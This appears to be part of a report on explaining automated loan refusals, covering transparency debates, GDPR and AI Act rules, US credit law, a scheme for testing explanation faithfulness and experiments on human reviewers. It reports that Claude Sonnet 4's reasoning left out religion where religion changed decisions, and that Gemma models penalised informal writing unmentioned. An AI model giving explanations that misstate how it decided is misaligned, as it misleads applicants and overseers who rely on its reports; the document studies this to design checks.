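A loan officer may be unable to give the real reasons for a refusal, just as the shoppers explaining their choice never mentioned the position of the stockings. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence that human decisions are often opaque. They worry that people overestimate how transparent human deciders are and so hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. They think it should be enough to explain a machine's decision by citing beliefs and goals, as people do when they explain each other's decisions. A hiring committee, for example, might say that a candidate's references were unconvincing, and nobody expects it to describe what happened in its members' brains.

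Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument against demanding more transparency from machines than from people. Its first premise is that opaque machines are at least as transparent as people, and its second is that, if so, the demand is a mistake. Hill disputes the second premise because people are opaque in ways that are fairly stable and similar from one person to the next, and long experience has shown roughly what to expect of them. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. They may discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways, so it is not enough for them to match a person's ability to cite reasons.

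The models that penalised casual language support Hill, since auditors had not thought to look for that preference. But Hill probably overstates how uniform people are. Two loan officers can treat the same file very differently. A bank can also run a program on thousands of test files before the program makes any real decisions, which it cannot do with a new employee. Hill's point applies best to a program that the bank updates often, because each update could make earlier tests out of date.

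Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are also little help in fixing technical faults. If a program misreads a decimal point and multiplies an applicant's debts by ten, it may be true that the program "believed" her debts were too high, but somebody needs to know how it reads numbers to fix the fault.

Barocas and colleagues object to the comparison itself. Employers, lenders and universities rarely let one person decide at will. They use formal rules and procedures, with several people in defined roles, partly to limit individual whims. Machine learning in these settings therefore replaces a bureaucracy rather than an individual mind. Bureaucracies often have to give reasons and allow challenges, and Barocas and colleagues cite the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's view that these requirements exist *because* individual deciders are inscrutable and prone to error. On this view, evidence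 that people are opaque strengthens the case for requiring reasons from a bank, whether it uses loan officers or software.

A decision can be arbitrary in two ways. A lender might apply different rules on different days, which also makes it hard for people to plan their lives. Or it might consistently apply one rule that has no good basis, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Software is good at preventing the first fault, but it can repeat the second thousands of times. Giving a reason for each refusal would help expose a bad rule, provided the reason accurately reflects how the software made the decision.

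However, requiring reasons may improve a program's decisions less than a person's. An officer who has to write down why she is refusing someone may notice that she has no good reason and change her mind. If a program writes its letter only after deciding, writing it can't change the decision.

Adams adds that others can often explain a human decision even if the person who made it cannot. A doctor's training and the hospital's rules help explain why the doctor admitted one patient and not another. Adams thinks AI decisions lack this kind of social explanation. But the difference is one of degree, since the training data and cutoff a bank chooses for its program can also explain a good deal about who gets a loan.

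*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes judges as black boxes whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and argues that risk-scoring algorithms should be simple, interpretable and public. It considers such algorithms more accountable than judges and much easier to fix, since appeals courts usually defer to the original judge. On this argument, a machine should be held to a higher standard than a judge because it can meet one. The argument doesn't support opaque programs, since an algorithm that is secret or too complicated to follow loses its advantage over judges.

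It seems reasonable, then, to hold the bank to one standard for all loan refusals but allow different ways of meeting it. The bank owes the applicant the reason whether a person or a program refused her. If it was a program, the bank can also be expected to check that the reason is true, because it can change one fact and run the decision again.

### Letting people test the decision

If that kind of check is what makes a reason trustworthy, an applicant might prefer to run the check herself. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes giving people rights to test automated decisions, and offers three grounds for treating algorithms differently from people:

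- **Scale.** An algorithm decides thousands of cases in the same way, which creates patterns that others can verify.
- **Interrogation.** Lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker, but an algorithm gives no testimony.
- **Precision.** If a person scores 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80, a test can establish exactly what would have made the difference.

The company would not have to disclose how its model works, and in high-risk areas a licensed representative would do the testing for the person. A representative could submit the refused applicant's file with a higher income or a different postcode and find the same options that Vaassen wants her to have.

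A language model produces something like testimony, which weakens the second ground, but its account of its own decisions is unreliable enough that testing would still be useful. Testing depends on the representative thinking of the right fact to change, and changing only the applicant's race may reveal nothing, as with the car insurer. Even if a test shows which fact made the difference, it doesn't show whether the bank was entitled to rely on that fact.

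Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, questions whether more openness is the right remedy in automated decision-making. Full access to IMPACT, for example, would have helped the dismissed teachers show that it was unreliable, but they needed the school system to stop using it.

### What the requirement costs in independence

If a program must hand over to a person every decision it cannot explain, how much independence it loses depends on which decisions need an explanation. The lender in the earlier example received 2,000 applications, approved 1,400 and refused 600. Suppose its program can adequately explain 90% of its approvals and 90% of its refusals, and one in ten refused applicants asks for a reason.

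| What the bank must explain | Decisions that need a reason | Decisions that go to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 2,000 | 200 |
| Decisions that someone asks about | 60 | 6 |
| High-stakes decisions, here all refusals | 600 | 60 |

Requiring an explanation for every decision would send 200 cases to loan officers, including 140 approvals that hardly anybody would dispute. The burden would be greater elsewhere in the bank. Robbins gives the example of software that flags suspicious card payments and blocks the card until the customer confirms the payment. The customer can confirm a payment without knowing why the software flagged it. If the bank had to explain every flag, it would have to give up its most accurate software or employ people to review payments, with little benefit to customers.

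With **explaining on request**, the figure of six depends on what happens when the program has no reason to give. If an officer then decides the case afresh, the program keeps nearly all its independence. If the bank must be able to explain any decision someone might ask about, it has to prepare for all 600 refusals, since it cannot know who will ask. Explaining on request also protects people unevenly. Robbins points out that someone wrongly refused by an algorithm may have no way of knowing that there is anything to complain about. Rubel and colleagues report that many people who lose a home or a job through automated screening never learn why.

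**Requiring explanations only where stakes are high** fits the arguments best. Rubel and colleagues limit their claims to important parts of a person's life, Vaassen is concerned with life-changing decisions, and Robbins ties the need for an explanation to possible harm. Robbins objects that once we specify which decisions need explanations, the principle is no longer about AI. That is an advantage in the dispute over double standards, because the same rule would apply to a human loan officer.

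It is hard to decide which cases are high-stakes. A small loan to repair a car may determine whether an applicant keeps her job, and the program may not have that information. If the program sorts the cases, the sorting is another decision that affects people and may need explaining. Treating every refusal as high-stakes avoids the sorting but leaves out harmful approvals. In the lender's case, 140 of the people it approved will default, and some of them would have been better off without the loan.

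If the program is an opaque learning system, Robbins's own rule is much more restrictive than any row of the table. The program could not refuse anyone, so all 600 refusals would go to officers. A program with hand-written rules could decide all 2,000 cases alone. The choice of program can therefore affect independence more than the choice among the three versions.

All these figures depend on the bank being able to tell an adequate reason from one that only sounds plausible. A language model can write a plausible letter for every refusal, and if a plausible letter is enough, no refusal will go to a person. The requirement would then favor programs that sound reasonable. To prevent this, the bank would have to check, for at least a sample of decisions, whether the cited reasons affected the outcome, and treat a false reason as if none had been given.

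A bank that takes the duty seriously should explain refusals without being asked, and let the program approve most loans without explanation. The same rule would have helped Carmen Arroyo, because the screening company would have had to say which record it had found or leave the decision to somebody who could look it up.

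## Legal limits on what a system may decide alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has restricted fully automated decisions, including banks' loan refusals, since 2018. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties on human oversight and explanation, but some do not apply yet. American credit law leaves lenders much freer to automate but requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit.

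### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so applicants don't have to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

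The bank may still let its program decide alone in three situations:

- the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the applicant's interests;
- the applicant has explicitly consented.

In the first and third cases, she can demand that a person step in, give her own view and contest the decision. Even then, the decision may not rest on religion, ethnic origin, health or a few other sensitive characteristics, unless she has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Sex and age are not among these characteristics, though other laws forbid discrimination on those grounds.

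Article 15 lets her ask what the bank knows about her. If a machine made the decision, the bank's answer must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for her.

A loan refusal may still fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer signs it. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the officer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review must be more than a token gesture. The "necessary for a contract" exception is also disputed. The authorities read it narrowly, so a bank could hardly use it if a less intrusive method would work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal is part of a larger package of changes to digital law. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers expect to agree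 on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

### When a score counts as a decision

A German woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but kept the weights secret. It added that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. This applies when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, according to the wording quoted by Michalsons, a law firm. The court relied on a finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". TLT, another law firm, points out that under a narrower reading, SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would have owed the applicant no explanation.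 The bank would have owed one but would not have had the details of the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that two of Article 22's three conditions were hardly in dispute. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and refusing credit is the kind of decision the article covers. The parties disagreed about the third condition, whether a score sent to someone else counts as a decision. The judges sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to settle whether German law provided a valid exemption.

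The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision in two. Suppose one company's language model writes "recommend refusal" and an officer at the bank agrees in 98 cases out of 100. The model's recommendation could well count as the decision, though the judgment doesn't set a percentage of agreement at which it would. Frequent agreement alone can't be conclusive, because an officer who examines every file carefully will also often agree with an accurate model.

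### What the applicant can demand to know

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment in her case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation of the decision must enable her to understand and challenge it.

The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German privacy blog. She must also be able to tell which of her data went into the decision, according to a summary in Lawyers Week. Giving her a complicated formula is not enough, but the judges suggested that telling her how far the result would have changed with different data might be enough.

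For the applicant from group B, whom the bank refused with a score of 0.325, that could mean being told that she would have got the loan with an income of 0.65 instead of 0.40. If the bank believes its method is a trade secret, it can't simply refuse to answer her. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the bank's interest against hers.

### Whether a language model's own explanation would be enough

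A language model can easily write a concise and intelligible letter, but it is harder to ensure that the letter describes the procedure "actually applied". Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning usually left out religion, even where changing it had changed a loan decision, so a letter based on that reasoning would often describe a procedure the model had not followed. The judgment concerned a scoring company, not a language model, but its standard gives no extra weight to an explanation written by the system that made the decision.

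It is also hard to say which data the model used, because the model reads the whole application, including its tone. Two Gemma models refused some applicants partly for writing informally. A refusal letter would omit this if it listed only income and debts. Listing everything in the file would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone challenge the refusal.

So an unchecked self-explanation probably wouldn't satisfy the court, but a checked one might. The bank could treat the model's letter as a draft, change the facts it cites, rerun the decision several times and send the letter only if those facts made the difference. Varying the data, as the judges suggested, would provide much the same information, and ordinary software can do it without the model having any self-knowledge. If the reruns show that religion made the difference, rewriting the letter won't fix the problem, because the refusal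 itself would normally be unlawful.

### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system that assesses people's creditworthiness as *high-risk*. Article 14 requires the developer of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

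Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A program could refuse loans overnight with no officer on duty and still comply, provided the people responsible for it could monitor it and intervene. The article restricts a program's independence less directly than Article 22 of the GDPR does, because it requires human control but leaves the bank some choice about when to use it.

Article 86 gives the person a right to ask the organisation using the system, here the bank, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (text reproduced in *Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The right covers decisions that the organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

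The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers a loan refusal that an officer made after reading a program's recommendation, because the article, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Covering such decisions is the article's main addition to the GDPR, since it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

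### Which European duties apply in December 2026

Many papers say that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems took effect on 2 August 2026. That was the original plan, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of them a few days before the deadline. For a bank that uses AI to assess applicants, the position is now:

| Rule | Subject | Applies to the bank in December 2026? |
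|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Information about the logic | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions without a person | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of a decision | In force since 2 August 2026, but probably not for existing systems |

The Act's amended timetable, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. This delays Article 14, which is in that chapter, but not Article 86, which is outside it and still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, confirms that the amendment did not change that date.

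But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this exempts every credit system in use in December 2026 from Article 86, possibly for years. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the preamble describes it mainly as relief from new requirements and certification. An applicant who wants an explanation now would be much safer relying on the GDPR.

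Official guidance doesn't settle the matter. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk rules and doesn't mention Article 86. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still use 2 August 2026 as the cutoff for older systems, although the amended law has moved it. The delay came largely from missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

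The amendment also removes one excuse for not measuring unfairness by adding Article 4a, which allows banks to use sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The bank has to restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected. The article does not require a bank that only uses a system to look for bias.

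### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and failing to reach the lender's minimum score is not a specific enough reason.

The official commentary on the rules requires the lender's stated reasons to be the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, so a letter that cited the applicant's debts when her postcode was the deciding factor would break the rule, however convincing it was. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

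The European court requires more detail than the American rule does, and Article 22 restricts whether a machine may decide at all. The American rule has one advantage for the applicant, because the refusal comes with either the reasons or a notice that she can ask for them. Article 15 helps her only if she already knows that she can ask.

### Colorado's change of course

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required companies that use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes that duty, as the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

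Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. According to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, companies must announce their use of such tools, keep records for three years, explain individual decisions in plain language, correct errors and offer meaningful human review. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* says the state's attorney general must issue detailed rules on disclosure by the same day.

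Colorado thus kept the duty to give reasons and dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. Other laws still forbid discrimination there, but the change shows that the two duties are separate. The lender with the 15% limit on postcodes could state its reason truthfully in every letter and still reject group B far more often than group A. No applicant would be able to detect the gap from a letter, because finding it requires comparing the two groups' rejection rates.

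### Acting alone only after a check

A bank could go further than these laws require and let its program act alone only when the explanation for a decision has passed a test. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains such a rule. It could work like this:

1. The program makes a decision and writes down at most four reasons for it.
2. Separate software changes each cited fact and runs the decision again several times. If the result stays the same, it flags the explanation.
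3. The software then changes facts that the explanation leaves out, including religion, sex and postcode. If one of these changes the result, it flags the explanation.
4. The bank sends out decisions without a flag. A loan officer decides the others.

The limit of four stops the program from passing by listing every fact in the file. The test would still flag a sound explanation if the applicant had two sufficient grounds for refusal, and it would miss a factor that nobody had thought to change, such as informal writing.

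Suppose the program makes 10,000 decisions, and 500 have unfaithful explanations. The test flags 400 of those explanations and 475 of the 9,500 faithful ones. The right-hand column shows a stricter version of the test.

| | Test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanations flagged | 400 | 475 |
| Sound explanations flagged | 475 | 1,900 |
| Decisions for an officer | 875 | 2,375 |
| Time at 15 minutes each | 219 hours | 594 hours |
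| Unfaithful explanations that pass | 100 | 25 |

With the first test, the program still decides 91% of cases alone, and the share of unfaithful explanations among those falls from 5% to 1.1%. Officers spend about 33 minutes for each unfaithful explanation it flags. The stricter test flags another 75 unfaithful explanations, but officers spend five hours for each. Whether the extra time is justified depends on how a wrong explanation affects people, so a bank might use the stricter test only for refusals.

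In practice, the bank wouldn't know that there were 500 unfaithful explanations. It could estimate the number by taking a random sample of the decisions that passed and testing them more thoroughly. A sample of 300 should contain about three unfaithful explanations. The bank should also count them by group. If the 500 were split evenly between groups A and B, and the test caught 240 in group A but only 160 in group B, then 90 of the 100 it missed would concern group B.

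The test measures only faithfulness. An explanation that correctly gave religion as the reason would pass the second step, so the bank also needs a list of forbidden reasons. A decision that passes still legally counts as made solely by a machine, so in the EU the bank would need one of the three exceptions, and the applicant could generally still ask for a person to review the decision.

### Whether human reviewers catch unfair recommendations

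The plan assumes that the officers who receive the 875 flagged cases will put them right. Two recent experiments give reason to doubt it.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system, which was discriminatory for some participants and had been made fair for others. Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. Those who worked with the fair system made choices that were less biased by gender, though still affected by their own biases. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the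 researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to overrule a system.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates had matched qualifications, and their names and memberships indicated whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI, or when its recommendations favoured no racial group, people chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some people who thought them poor or unimportant.

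One intervention helped a little. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype.

A loan officer who answers for real losses might take more care than the reviewers in these experiments did. But greater care may not help much, because an unfair recommendation about one person often looks reasonable, as Todd Baker's rejection did. The reviewers saw a recommendation without seeing what the system would have recommended for the same person in another group.

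If officers corrected only half of the 400 unfaithful cases that reached them, the bank would spend its 219 hours and still send out 300 unfaithful explanations, 200 after review and 100 that had passed the test. It could probably improve on this by showing officers why the software flagged each case, for example that the program approved the same file when the applicant's religion was different. It could also have officers make their own decision before seeing the program's. Neither experiment tested showing officers the reason for a flag, so a bank would have to test it by adding files with known faults to the officers' queue and counting how many they caught.

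Such a count would also have legal value. If officers approve nearly everything the program recommends, including the planted faults, the bank will struggle to argue that a person made the decision.
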